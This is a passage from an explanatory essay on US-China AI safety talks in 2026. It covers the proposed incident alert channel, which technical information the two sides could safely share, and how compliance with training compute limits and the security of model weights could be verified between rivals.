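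They apply these tests to four kinds of work: methods for verifying what an AI developer is doing, shared protocols, shared infrastructure, and evaluations of models. Verification methods and protocols do best. A way to prove that a chip did a particular calculation is useful to both sides, and neither needs to reveal its best models to develop it. Evaluations are riskier. To test whether a model could help somebody make a virus more dangerous, an evaluator needs good questions about dangerous viruses, and a rival may learn from those questions what the evaluator's government knows.

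Security practices are not one of their main categories, but the same tests give a fairly clear result. American and Chinese engineers could discuss published standards, including RAND's five levels, with little risk because they are public. They could probably also discuss how to screen staff or limit the number of copies of a file. Describing how a particular developer has applied those practices would clearly fail the test on sensitive information.

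EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports a similar view from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Chan thinks the two countries might begin cooperating through limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust could delay even those.

### American-Chinese talks in 2026

The American and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. In September the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He called moving towards more transparency between the two leading AI powers very important (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). The American side kept its controls on chip exports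 out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese Commerce Ministry said the two countries held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House later that week. They set up a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

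By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

If criminals stole the weights of an American model, US officials might want to warn China, since the criminals could use the model against Chinese banks as well as American ones. But they would be very unlikely to reveal through this channel how much they knew if Chinese intelligence had stolen the weights. In the first hours they might not know who was responsible, and a cautious official would probably wait before sending a warning.

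In a speech on November 10, Bessent also said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to the reposted news story *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The story also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. By Bucknall and colleagues' standards, general testing methods would be fairly safe to share, but the test questions for dangerous capabilities would not.

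The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports his argument that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks is for American developers to stay ahead. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety but gives no details, and Bessent did not mention one in the remarks AsiaOne reported. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

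Neither government has published a commitment to give evidence about how its developers protect their weights. The talks have gone ahead even though each side suspects the other. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Former American officials have defended the talks partly by arguing that they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives officials in Beijing a reason to say little about security.

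China's foreign ministry also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, though it is willing to continue the dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). An arrangement open to every UN member would have trouble offering more than the public statement in the bottom tier, because it would presumably have to give every state whatever it gave to one.

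### Proving a training limit and proving security

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns limits on what a developer may train or deploy. Compliance with these limits is easier to prove to a rival than good security is, because a large training run needs many chips, which inspectors can count.

Suppose two states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An inspector visits a data centre every 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and finds 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Between two visits, the site can therefore have done at most

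10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 7,800,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵

operations, which is below the limit. The inspector has learned this without seeing any code or weights.

The developer could still cheat by continuing the same run after the visit, splitting it between sites, or using less precise numbers, which the chips handle faster. To address this, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of its current weights for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep a record of the training that produced the snapshots. An inspector could then pick some snapshots and repeat short stretches of the recorded training to check whether it produces them. Governments would also track chip sales so that no developer could build up a secret stock.

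*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But the paper adds that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment, so a government signing an agreement today could not rely on all six.

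Weight security is harder to verify than the number of chips in a building. A state that claims its developer is secure is claiming that no machine, supplier or employee gives an attacker a usable way in. To support that claim, it has to show how it has closed each possible route, and a rival's experts could search the evidence for one it missed. The claim also goes out of date sooner, because the number of chips changes slowly, while a new contractor or an unrepaired flaw can undo a developer's security within hours.

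The difficulty is greatest at the top of RAND's scale. SL5 means that a developer could probably stop the world's best intelligence services, including China's. To prove SL5 to China, the United States would have to show Chinese officials defences whose main purpose is to keep out Chinese intelligence. The transparency trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is therefore unusually severe, because the defences are themselves the secret and the United States could not move them elsewhere before the inspectors arrive, as it could with an unrelated secret.

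One reply is that the proof can be weaker, since a state has its own reasons to guard its weights. A government that promises to prevent theft is mostly promising to do what it already wants to do, as Russia was with its plutonium, whereas one that promises to limit training gives up something it wants and may be tempted to cheat. This is a good argument for accepting photographs or certificates instead of visits. The argument is weaker when security is expensive and slows research, because a developer in a race may neglect security while its government assures everyone that it is adequate.

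Another reply is that the two governments could assure each other only up to SL3, which covers criminal gangs and dishonest employees but not the rival's spies. Both have reason to fear such thieves, and the necessary measures are fairly well known, so describing them would reveal less. The Americans made the same compromise in their nuclear programme in Russia, where they designed systems to stop a small gang and not an army. An SL3 certificate would not settle the dispute over Chinese espionage, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would say that terrorists are the more urgent problem.

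Inspectors could also measure some parts of security from outside, such as compliance with the diffusion rule's cap on how fast data could leave the machines that held weights. A monitoring device on the outgoing cables, like those Baker and colleagues describe, could do this without revealing the rest of the defences. It would not detect an employee carrying out a disk. American engineers would also be unhappy with a Chinese-approved device on their cables, so the two sides would first need equipment that both could take apart and examine.

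The United States would also get less assurance than it gave. Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, and a promise to secure weights that anyone can download has no value. China could offer assurance about models that its companies keep private or have not yet released, but American officials would first have to find out which models those were, and Chinese officials might well consider the list secret.
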